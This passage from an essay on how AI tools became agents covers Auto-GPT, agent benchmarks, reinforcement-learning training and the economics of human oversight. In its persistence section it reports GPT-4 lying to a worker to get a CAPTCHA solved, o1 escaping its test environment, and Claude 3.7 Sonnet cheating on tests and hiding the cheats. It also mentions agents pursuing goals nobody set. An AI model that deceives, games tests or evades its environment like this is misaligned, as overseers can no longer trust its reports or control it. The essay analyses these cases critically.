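where τ is a threshold. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed", a calculator's answer to 400 ÷ 1400 makes "29%" much easier to guess. If it cuts the penalty from 2.3 to 0.7, the gain is 1.6, and with a threshold of 1 the call survives. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls. It learned to call the programs by itself, and beat a version of GPT-3 about 25 times its size at completing factual statements.

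This model learned to use software because doing so helped it predict text, not because anyone rewarded it for reaching a goal. It came about as close as any of these systems to a predictor becoming an agent through ordinary training. Schick and colleagues still had to set up the procedure and choose the five programs, all of which only supplied information. They also limited the model to one call per input so that it would not get stuck calling programs forever.

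Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, put it back in. According to Fast Company, he had wanted an AI agent to email him the day's AI news and found that existing models were bad at long-term planning. On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he published Auto-GPT. The user typed in a role and up to five goals, and the program wrote its own list of tasks and worked through them using a web browser and files. It became the most popular new project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Within two weeks somebody had set up a copy called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some unpleasant tweets. Wilson had predicted such a fool in 2005, but this one did no damage because the software wasn't good enough.

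### Why the agents of 2023 stalled

In *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, a Tom's Hardware reviewer tried both programs and found no practical use for either. Auto-GPT also did poorly when Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested it on 50 WebShop orders in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*. With GPT-4, it completed 24 per cent of the orders correctly. It bought something in 68 per cent of cases, so about two in three of its purchases were wrong. With the weaker GPT-3.5 it completed 12 per cent correctly, and with Vicuna, a small free model, it completed none, because Vicuna couldn't write a command in the right format.

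*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are tedious for a person but not hard, such as finding the enrolment figure for a clinical trial on a government website. People answered 92 per cent correctly. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores of 4 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 5 per cent for Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop. GPT-4 reached 14.6 per cent when a person chose its add-on programs for each question. The loop had added one point and the person more than ten, which was a decent argument for passive tools at the time. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked for Auto-GPT, concluded that a human working with GPT-4 gave the best score for the time spent.

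Agents failed partly because errors compound over many steps. If a model takes the right step 95 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes five steps in a row about 77 per cent of the time and fifty steps about 8 per cent of the time. METR's agents often failed in this way. In one test, an agent had to write a fake email meant to steal a university password from a student who had agreed to be the target. The agent took more than a hundred actions, but early on it had researched somebody else with the same name, and it wrote the email for that person.

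Limited memory made this worse. The common version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens, pieces of text averaging three-quarters of a word. If each pass through the loop adds 500 tokens, the text reaches that limit after 16 passes and the scaffold has to drop something. METR's simplest agent dropped its earliest actions. An agent that no longer has a record of a failed attempt is likely to try it again, which helps explain why Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating the same steps. Running the loop was also expensive, because the scaffold sends the whole text again on every pass. At GPT-4's price of 3 cents per 1,000 tokens, those 16 passes would cost about $2, not counting the charge for the model's output.

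A scaffold can easily detect a loop, but interrupting it doesn't give the model a new approach, so loops were harder to fix than *On AutoGPT*, an essay from that spring, had predicted. Better models made the difference. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of about 65 per cent on GAIA's public questions, which come from the same collection as the set behind the 2023 scores but are a different set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 65 per cent in one scaffold, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about 50 per cent both in that scaffold and in another. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of scaffold, at least in that comparison. Modest improvements in models had large effects because errors compound over many steps. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step gets through fifty steps 61 per cent of the time.

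### Users wrap the tool

In 2023 some people were already saying that Auto-GPT had been inevitable. The general claim is that tools become agents whatever their makers intend, and people have proposed four different mechanisms for this.

In the simplest case, users turn the model into an agent themselves. A language model outputs text, and computers can run text as commands, so anyone with access to both can connect them. If enough people have access and some of them want work done for them, somebody will write a loop that runs the model's output. One commenter recalled that this happened within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020. It took little programming skill. Yohei Nakajima, who created BabyAGI, told Fortune (2023) that he was mainly an investor and not a software developer. His original program only wrote to-do lists, and other people added the part that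 carried out the tasks.

The best objection has two parts: wrapping a weak model produces a weak agent, as the scores from 2023 show, and a model's owner can refuse to serve people who wrap it. The first part had lost most of its force by 2026 because the models had improved, but the second still holds for any company that keeps its model on its own computers. The argument therefore shows that people will soon build agents around a capable tool on open sale. It is the strongest of the four arguments, but it concerns only what people do with a tool.

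### The model imitates people who have goals

A different argument starts from Bengio's observation that a network trained to predict human text also picks up its writers' goal-directed habits. If so, a model trained only to imitate should already behave like an agent when the text calls for one.

ReAct supports this, since PaLM could play the part of someone doing chores after reading a couple of examples. An incident from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, recounted on the website If Anyone Builds It, supports it too. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Nobody had to train it specifically to make excuses, because text on the internet contains many examples.

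But a model can play a part without having a goal of its own. ChatGPT would plan a robbery for a character in a novel and, in the next conversation, help a shopkeeper prevent one. One sceptic said in 2023 that such models react to a stimulus and then go silent. Imitating people also gives models a good deal of human restraint. In METR's fake-email test, the agent refused so often that the testers had to overwrite ten refusals, about 6 per cent of its actions, to keep it going.

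Evidence from after 2024 doesn't help much with this argument, because the leading companies were by then training their models to act, and outsiders can't tell which habits came from the text and which from the later training. The earlier models show that imitation makes a tool easy to convert into an agent. The loop could be so short because imitation had already supplied most of the skills.

### The best plan gives the tool power

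In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers someone who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, using the resources that person controls. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the cleverest. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan looks. In Karnofsky's program, the list of possible actions A would include "run this program again with *execute* in the last line", and the predictor would give it a high score. The argument doesn't depend on any text or on users who like programming.

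The title is misleading, since the tool only has to rank plans, not want anything. Armstrong added that the recommendation might not be obvious. It could be a long plan that creates an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that they in effect act on its behalf.

A commenter objected that a tool told to "do X and stop" will do just that, as Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that the tool would stop only after presenting a plan, which could still be to build an agent. His logic is right, but he assumes a search wide enough to cover every use of every resource, including the tool itself, whereas Google Maps searches only roads. However wide the search, a person also has to read the recommendation and accept it.

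None of the agents described above came about in this way. Richards and Nakajima already wanted an agent, so no model had to recommend one. A weaker version of the argument is believable, though. If a travel agency asks a chatbot about its backlog of bookings, the chatbot may well suggest buying an AI agent, and that could be good advice. Another commenter on *Tools want to become agents* asked how anyone would stop people from adding agency to a tool in small steps, when each step seems sensible at the time. That gradual process requires no cunning from the tool, and it describes the history better than Armstrong's argument does.

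### Long tasks select for persistence

Nate Soares of MIRI made the remaining argument in 2023, partly to answer people who said that language models had turned out not to want things. He replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact. Any long task in the real world runs into unforeseen obstacles, and a system will succeed only if it keeps returning to its target after each one. So if developers train systems to succeed at long tasks, they will get systems that behave as though they want something, whatever is going on inside them. Soares added that the target need not be the one the developers intended, just as evolution shaped people to have descendants and they went on to invent contraception.

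If Anyone Builds It gives two examples from recent models. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by cheating, and users complained that it hid the cheats in other files. In the hotel website example, such a model might leave the mistaken "+ 1" alone and add a line that returns 4 whenever the dates are 3 and 7 March. The scaffold would still report that all tests had passed. In the 2026 incidents that Bengio discusses, agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them.

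The best reply builds on an example Soares used in 2017 to explain how hard it is to give a machine a sensible goal. A machine whose only goal is a full cauldron might flood the room to make sure the cauldron is full. A commenter in the discussion of Karnofsky's prediction pointed out that a robot running on a language model would simply fill the cauldron, and stop if asked, because the model had learned from human text what people mean by such a request. This is a good objection to the older fear of machines that take instructions too literally, but a weaker one to Soares's later argument, which is about what further training does to such a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably understood what "fix the code" meant, and it cheated anyway because cheating had worked during training.

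Soares's conclusion also requires more than persistence within one job. An agent can try a hundred ways to get a test to pass and then stop for good once it does. In the incidents so far, systems have gone too far in pursuing a score or a task somebody set. None of the incidents shows a system carrying a private aim from job to job, though a single year of incidents is little evidence.

This mechanism explains what happens to a model after its developers decide to train it on long tasks, so it can't explain that decision. OpenAI's o1 is a partial exception. OpenAI trained it mainly to reason at length before answering hard questions, which is reasonable to want from a tool. If that training also taught it to work around obstacles, it had that habit before anyone put it in a loop. That would be drift in the proper sense, and o1 is the best example of it here.

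### Drift and decision

Of the four mechanisms, only persistence has changed the models themselves in a way their makers didn't intend. The other developments were deliberate. OpenAI's researchers built a browser for GPT-3 and chose which buttons to leave out. Richards wrote a loop, and some developers finished Nakajima's. Later the companies stopped relying on wrappers and trained their models to act as agents. In December 2025, Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable results had become the major new stage of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). That January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" within months.

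*If Anyone Builds It* says that engineers can't make an AI a docile tool by wishing, and also that the laboratories are trying to make their AIs agentic because it is good business. Both can be true, but if the laboratories were trying to build agents, their failure to prevent them explains very little. One reader of the discussion about the cauldron, unimpressed by the good sense of current models, wrote that "none of this matters if someone trains a hyperdesperate superplanning simplewanter", a worry that depends on someone training such a system.

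The claim that agents were inevitable is partly right. Once a company sells a good language model to millions of people, a few of them will put it in a loop, and if the model keeps improving, their agents will improve too, even if nobody trains it to act. It is hard to say how good agents would be by now without that training. METR expected in 2023 that further training would produce much more competent agents, even if the training aimed at something else, and later scores don't separate the effect of training to act from that of models getting better at everything. A company that wanted only tools would have had to control who used its model and what their software did with the replies. OpenAI instead opened ChatGPT to plugins in 2023, which let other firms connect their services to it.

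## Whether acting makes a system better at thinking

Some of the first ChatGPT plugins only improved its answers. One let the model search the web, and another let it run short programs to check its arithmetic. Gwern had predicted something like this in 2016. People usually expected agents to win for economic reasons, because an agent gets more done than a system that waits for people. Gwern accepted that, but also thought agents would be better at answering questions, because a system that can choose what to read, compute and test will learn more than one that can't. If so, even a laboratory interested only in knowledge would have a reason to build them.

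Suppose a company wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a new glue fails. Each test shows only whether the glue held at one temperature. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand of them to get within a degree, while one that picks the temperatures can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs 10. In general, getting the error down to ε takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε when the temperatures are random and to log(1/ε) when the system picks them. Gwern takes this result from a survey of active learning, the study of programs that choose their own training examples, and notes that it comes from a toy problem. For ordinary experiments, Gwern mentions gains of 50 per cent or more over naive designs.

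Choosing examples also helps because people's records of their own work have gaps. Professionals tend to avoid basic mistakes, so a recording of their work rarely shows a network what happens after one. For example, an experienced travel agent rarely enters a departure date earlier than the arrival date, so a program trained only on recordings of travel agents may not be able to handle the error message. A program that practises on the website will make the mistake itself and learn how to recover.

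Gwern counts many kinds of choice as actions, including some deep inside the machine.

| What the system chooses | Example | What changes outside the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of its input to concentrate on ("attention") | Looks harder at the blurred corner of a photograph | Nothing |
| How long to compute | Spends more steps on a harder question | Nothing |
| Which examples to learn from | Asks for cat photographs after seeing 99 dogs and one cat | Nothing, if a person collects them |
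| How to build the next network | Tries different numbers of layers | Nothing directly |
| What to do in an environment | Moves a robot arm until it grips a cup | The cup moves |

Gwern sees no sharp boundary between these levels and concludes that "It's actions all the way down." That may be true, but it makes the argument less damaging to tools. Large language models, including GPT-3, rely on attention, yet GPT-3 could only return text. Karnofsky could have accepted every row except the last and still had a tool. Even the glue tests don't require an agent, because the system could print "500 degrees" and wait for a technician to do the heating. That works for ten tests, but a system that learns from millions of experiments can't wait for a technician each time.

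### An agent can always act as a tool

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can decline to take any action except communicating, and it then behaves exactly like a tool. Let T be all the ways of behaving open to a tool and A all those open to an agent. Everything in T is also in A, so

max S(π) over A ≥ max S(π) over T

where π is a way of behaving and S(π) is its score on some job. The two sides are equal if actions don't help with the job, and the agent comes out ahead if they do.

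The logic is sound, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers never train either. They have to search for good behaviour with limited data, and A is much larger than T. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from its experiments.

For years that assumption failed. OpenAI's Universe agents could in principle use the whole web but learned almost nothing from it, while GPT-3 became useful by training on text. Looking things up did not help PaLM answer questions based on Wikipedia, and running GPT-4 in a loop hardly improved its results on GAIA. According to the proof, an ideal system would have ignored these extra abilities whenever they got in the way, but the real systems got stuck repeating themselves.

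The proof also leaves out safety. A chemist might ask which of two compounds is more stable, and an agent might get a more accurate answer by ordering samples and heating them. S would rise with the accuracy of the answer but would not fall if the heating started a fire in the laboratory. Developers could subtract the harm from S, and the inequality would still hold, since an ideal agent would do nothing whenever acting was too dangerous. But they would need to anticipate every harm and put the right number on it, and people proposed tools because they doubted that anyone could do this.

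### Rewarding correct answers

Gwern's best example of a system that got better at thinking by acting is AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself. In 2024 and 2025, laboratories achieved a similar improvement in language models by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the method. The model receives a problem x and writes out a solution y. A checking program returns a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is exactly right, or if a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers θ to raise

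J(θ) = E[r]

which is just the proportion of attempts that succeed, averaged over all the problems. No person has to write a model solution or grade anything, so the process can run on a huge scale.

GRPO, a popular version of the method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training program rescales these differences, then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing, as happened to DeepMind's system in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To learn from a problem, the model must therefore already be able to solve it occasionally, which models trained on enough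 mathematics could do.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's leading model at the time. On AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 averaged 74 per cent and GPT-4o averaged 12. In programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o. With more reinforcement learning or more time to think, o1's score kept improving. The gains over GPT-4o were much smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (from 88 to 91 per cent), and on some writing tasks human judges did not prefer o1-preview, an early version, to GPT-4o.

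These scores don't isolate the effect of the rewards, because o1 and GPT-4o were different models and o1 had as much time to think as OpenAI would allow. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a cleaner comparison with its R1 model in January 2025. It took a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it with rewards alone, without any worked solutions to imitate. This training raised the model's score on the same exam from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and DeepSeek called the trained version R1-Zero. R1 itself, which also learned from some worked examples, scored 79.8 per cent.

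Noam Brown, who worked on o1 after building poker programs, explained in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that mathematics suited the method because some problems, like a Sudoku puzzle, are hard to solve but easy to check. Other questions are as hard to check as to answer. He gave the example of the capital of Bhutan, which someone who doesn't know it can't work out by thinking. He also pointed out that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than the top humans if it had to play instantly.

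Thinking for 30 seconds is not an action in Karnofsky's sense. The model writes text that nobody has to read and then gives an answer, and nothing happens in the world until somebody uses it. An experimental OpenAI model thought for much longer in July 2025, when it attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in two sessions of four and a half hours, the same time the students get. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reported that it had no internet access or mathematical software. It solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and only 26 of the 630 students did better. It gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Alex Wei, one of its developers, took as a good sign because models often make something up when they don't know.

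That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system has to act to think well. Gwern's argument is more plausible as a claim about training, since the model did learn by trial and error. But its training environment was a set of problems and a way of grading answers, and a model trained that way can be used only to answer questions.

### What the rewards add

Some researchers doubted that the training made models any cleverer. Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asked whether reward-trained models could solve problems that their base models couldn't solve at all. They gave both kinds of model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

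pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A made-up example with two problems, A and B, shows how this can reverse a ranking.

| | Chance on A, one attempt | Chance on B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | Over 99% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training can make a model far more reliable on one problem while removing a rare but correct approach to another. Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the larger base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

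A model with 128 attempts may hit the right number by accident. To check whether lucky guesses explained this result, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of school problems, the base model had found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The researchers concluded that the training taught the model no new ways of reasoning and only made it more likely to use the successful ones it already had. Training a model to copy a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems it could solve.

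The study is careful and counts against the most ambitious version of Gwern's claim, at least for the models it covers. Those models were small by the standards of the leading laboratories, which train for longer and on many more problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The idea makes sense given how GRPO works. A model that fails a hard problem eight times out of eight learns nothing from it, but if it starts with easier problems, it may later succeed once in eight, and training can then reinforce the successful attempt.

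A model can become a much better agent without new ideas by doing reliably what it can already do sometimes. Reliability matters because errors compound over a long task, and an agent buying a plane ticket can't make 256 attempts and keep the best one. If rewards only make good behaviour more consistent, that may disappoint people hoping for new mathematics, but it is close to what Auto-GPT was missing.

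Yue and colleagues thought that one way past the limit might be to let models interact with an environment over many turns instead of writing a single answer. They wanted to improve reasoning, not automate jobs, but they still ended up recommending that models be trained as agents. OpenAI had already begun training agents when their study appeared in April 2025.

### From mathematics to web browsing

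Hunter Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make language models better at mathematics, and he hadn't been sure that the work behind o1 would succeed. He told Sequoia Capital that a model trained by a general method then scored higher than any of the several systems his team had built specially for mathematics. When the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and went back to try another route. Lightman had not expected this from a program that produces one piece of text after another. Brown and others had been discussing how to build in this behavior, and it appeared once they gave the model more time to think.

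A model that notices a mistake and tries something else can do what the agents of 2023 could not. Ilge Akkaya, another member of the team, hoped that the way the model handled obstacles in mathematics might carry over to other subjects. One of the interviewers recalled an OpenAI colleague saying that every job has obstacles and that workers get around them by reasoning. Soares had warned about nearly the same connection a year earlier.

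Isa Fulford, who led the Deep Research product with Josh Tobin, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that she and a few colleagues saw in early 2024 that the new training might also suit longer tasks. OpenAI was concentrating on mathematics and science at the time. Many people's jobs involve searching the web, judging sources and deciding where to look next, so Fulford's group started training models to browse, using "the same methods that we use to train reasoning models".

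Deep Research runs on a version of o3, o1's successor, with a browser and a tool for running Python programs. A user asks a question, the system usually asks for missing details, and after 5 to 30 minutes of searching it returns a report with citations. OpenAI trained it on difficult browsing tasks and let it work out its own strategy. At his earlier start-up, Tobin had built agents in the usual way, with programmers laying out the sequence of steps and a language model making some of the decisions. These agents were quick to prototype, but they broke down because nobody could foresee every situation and the models hadn't been trained to make those particular decisions. Tobin's "number one lesson of machine learning" is that developers get what they optimise for, so he wanted to reward the finished job.

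TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025) names recovery from failure as a main benefit of this approach. Tobin also explained why reinforcement learning hadn't worked when he and others tried it in 2015 and 2016. He borrowed the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Tobin said the field had been "trying to add the cherries before we had the cake". Karpathy said much the same about Universe.

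ChatGPT agent extended the method to actions that affect other people. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Edward Sun said that the team trained it with the same technique as o1. They gave the model a virtual computer with a text browser, a visual browser that can click and type, a command line and an image generator. They set it hard tasks and rewarded it for completing them correctly and efficiently, without telling it which tool to use when. To find a restaurant and book a table, for example, it might read reviews in the text browser, then switch to the visual one to look at the food and check for free tables. Sun said that the team ran hundreds of thousands of internet-connected virtual machines at once and that the training sometimes failed.

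Sun thought the team could reliably improve the model on any task they could grade. This helps explain how a method for passing mathematics exams came to be used for booking restaurants, since training works the same way whether r = 1 stands for a correct integral or a confirmed table. Casey Chu, who had worked on Operator, added that the model had to manage the basics of a web page before rewards could help, and that reaching this point had taken his team two or three years. The team code-named the project "World of Bits 2", after the work that Karpathy and his colleagues had published in 2017. Chu guessed that the new project used something like 100,000 times as much computing power as the original, though picking a date from a drop-down calendar was still the hardest task.

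The interviews are limited as evidence because Sequoia is a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and the staff were describing successful products shortly after launching them. Still, the order of events fits their account, since the reasoning models came first and the agents used the same training. Brown says he doubted OpenAI's talk of AGI before he joined, and then on his first day heard Altman describe it as the priority, above any single application. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the Olympiad model, told Scientific American that everything in the project also had to be useful for that larger goal.

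In Wei's account of the mathematics work, the search for better answers led to longer and longer tasks. The team started with school exercises that a good mathematician solves in a second or two, then moved to AIME problems, which take around 10 minutes each, and Olympiad problems, which take about 90. Researchers who measure progress by how long a task takes a person will naturally consider day-long tasks next, and most of those involve looking things up or trying things out.

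Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on the reasoning methods for years and that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic adopted them within a few months.

### Reading the web and changing it

By 2026, researchers could measure how much tools add to a model that can use them well. *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic's summary of its results on the test of the same name, covers 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 per cent by reasoning alone and 64.7 per cent when it could search the web and run code, a gain of about 200 correct answers. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and another model checked the records for answers that Mythos Preview had simply found online. Some of the gain may still have come from longer thinking,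 because the version with tools could also condense its notes and continue for up to 3 million tokens.

The gap was much wider on a test of 100 practical requests about PDF documents. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8 per cent of them by itself, 72.7 per cent with a scaffold and 87.6 per cent with Python tools. Whether this counts as better thinking is debatable. An accountant who can't open a spreadsheet program will also do badly on a test about spreadsheets, but nobody would call her less intelligent. Still, people who want an answer care whether it's right, and by that measure Gwern was correct. A good model answers better when it can look things up and calculate, and much better on some kinds of question.

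Neither result required the model to change anything that belonged to someone else. Searching, reading and running a calculation in a sealed-off program are actions in Gwern's broad sense, and a developer can allow them while forbidding purchases, messages and edits. Proof-checking software is an even safer environment, because a model can submit a thousand faulty drafts without doing any damage. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a form that a computer can verify. It also reports that they solved two open problems in black hole physics. A company that wanted only discoveries of this kind could limit a model to a library, a calculator and a proof checker. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would be even less agentic, because it would explain and predict without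 pursuing goals.

Deep Research shows that a restricted system can also be a popular product. Like WebGPT, it is an agent while it works but gives its user only a report. Fulford called it "read only" and said that this limited, for instance, what it could do with a user's private data. She told Sequoia Capital that ChatGPT agent carried a different kind of risk, because it could complete a task correctly but do harm on the way, for example by buying a hundred versions of a product to make sure the customer liked one.

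Reading a web page often requires acting on it, which makes a read-only rule limiting. Many shops show their stock only to visitors who click through a set of filters, and newspapers ask readers to log in. Deep Research's text browser couldn't do these things. Access to paywalled sources was one of its users' most common requests, and Operator's visual browser could provide it. OpenAI therefore had a reason to let the model click, type and log in to find better answers, and a browser that can fill in a search form can also fill in an order form. The company could have ruled out such actions by leaving out form-filling, as Nakano and colleagues did with WebGPT in 2021, but the model would have lost some accuracy because it would have missed whatever lay behind the forms.

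The desire for better answers probably explains much of the move toward agents. It explains why laboratories returned to reinforcement learning, trained models to keep going after a mistake, and gave them browsers and computers. These steps would have made sense even at a laboratory that sold nothing, and they produced most of the skill that an agent needs. But the desire for better answers doesn't explain why the finished system was allowed to spend money. Fulford said that the ChatGPT agent team worked backwards from the uses they had in mind, which included booking flights and buying things. Chu recalled that a colleague had studied what people typed into Operator and found many requests like "Research this trip for me, then book it," where the booking would not have improved the research.

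## What it costs to keep a person in the loop

An agent that books a trip saves its owner time, but it saves less whenever it stops to ask permission. If the owner is asleep when a cheap room turns up, the room may be gone by morning. Gwern based the economic argument for agents on delays like this. Keeping a person in the loop slows down an otherwise fast process, so a company that removes the person will tend to outcompete one that doesn't.

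Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a machine takes over a share p of a job and does that share s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-hour job includes half an hour for a manager to read and approve the result, so p is 0.95. If the other nine and a half hours of work become 100 times faster, they take 0.095 hours, or just under six minutes. The whole job then takes 0.595 hours, which is about 17 times faster than before. If the company also drops the approval, the job becomes about 105 times faster.

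| Speed of the rest of the job | Gain with approval | Gain without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 6.9 times | 10.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 16.8 times | 105 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 19.6 times | 1,053 times |

If a manager still has to approve the work, the gain stays below 20 times no matter how fast the machine gets. A company therefore loses little by keeping the manager when its machine is mediocre, but the loss grows as the machine improves, until it is nearly everything the machine could add. Gwern concluded that as AI improves, a firm may replace the person with a system that is worse in many ways but much faster or cheaper.

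Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the trading program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which Gwern calls "a crippling disadvantage". Profitable firms therefore can't put many people in the loop, and when something goes wrong, the staff may not understand it in time. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

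Trading is an extreme case because a tiny delay can wipe out the profit. Amdahl's law gives the time for a single job, but most offices do many at once. The manager in the example can approve 16 jobs in an eight-hour day while the machine works on others, and few customers will notice a half-hour wait. But if she earns $60 an hour, each approval costs $30. If the machine's share costs only a few dollars, her reading is the most expensive part of the job.

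Gwern also argued that people can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players may consult chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by relying mostly on the programs and choosing well among their suggestions. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings.

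The chess example is convincing for jobs in which the machine is better at every part. But a manager often knows things the machine doesn't, such as which customers hate early flights, while a chess player has no private information about the board. Gwern's other example, that human error causes most airline accidents, is weaker because accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

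Gwern's broadest claim is that agents are "what we and the free market want". People who ask Google Maps for a route would rather be at their destination without driving. Maes had said something similar about overloaded computer users in 1997, but Gwern added that competition puts pressure even on firms that would prefer to keep people involved. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change. He expected buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", which they were for years after 2016.

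### Software prices and wages

An agent may also earn its maker more money than a tool would. Suppose a small firm pays a bookkeeper $4,000 a month and spends $40 a month on accounting software. A better program might sell for $60 a month, because the firm will compare its price with those of other programs. An agent that did half the bookkeeper's work would replace $2,000 of monthly wages, so the firm would save money even if it paid $1,000 a month for the agent.

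A tool that let the bookkeeper finish in half the time would in principle be worth just as much, but the firm would save money only once it cut her hours or found her other profitable work. Until then, the tool would mainly lighten her workload. A seller can more easily charge for a saving that directly reduces payroll.

Wages set only a ceiling on the price of agents. If several companies sell equally good bookkeeping agents, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running them. A company can also spend heavily on agents without cutting jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's own use of agents with the cost of human labour, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that top researchers were running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Someone who earns $1 million a year costs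 about $4,000 per working day. If one researcher on that salary runs up a $23,000 bill in a day, the company pays for both, and the agents cost nearly six times as much as the researcher.

### When checking pays

All these savings depend on the agent doing the job properly. Because errors compound, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a 20-step job correctly only 36 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent accuracy at each step, that rises to 82 per cent.

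A firm that cares only about money should pay for a check when

c < q × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, q is the chance that the job is wrong, d is the share of wrong jobs that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from letting one through. The table gives the value of a check on the 20-step job by a reviewer who catches everything.

| Success per step | Jobs that go wrong | Value of a check if an error costs $200 | If an error costs $5,000 |
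|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | $128 | $3,200 |
| 99% | 18% | $36 | $910 |
| 99.9% | 2% | $4 | $99 |

A $30 approval is a bargain in the first row and barely worth it in the second when an error costs $200. In the third row, it saves money only if errors are expensive. A firm that follows this rule will therefore keep people in the loop until errors become rare or cheap.

Reviewers also get worse at their job as the machine improves. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow GPS directions and lose the ability to notice bad ones. The US Air Force had so much trouble hiring people to oversee its drones that, by Gwern's account, overwork was turning the ones it had into rubber stamps. If a reviewer catches half the errors, the check in the second row is worth $18, so the firm should drop it.

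The formula also leaves out any harm that the firm doesn't pay for. If an agent's mistake costs the firm $50 in refunds and a stranded family $2,000, the firm will use $50 for L. The people who proposed tool AI were worried about harms far larger than any company could pay for, and an ordinary calculation of costs and savings would count very little of those harms. The rule predicts what firms will do, which may be quite different from what is safe.

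### How much agents finish by themselves

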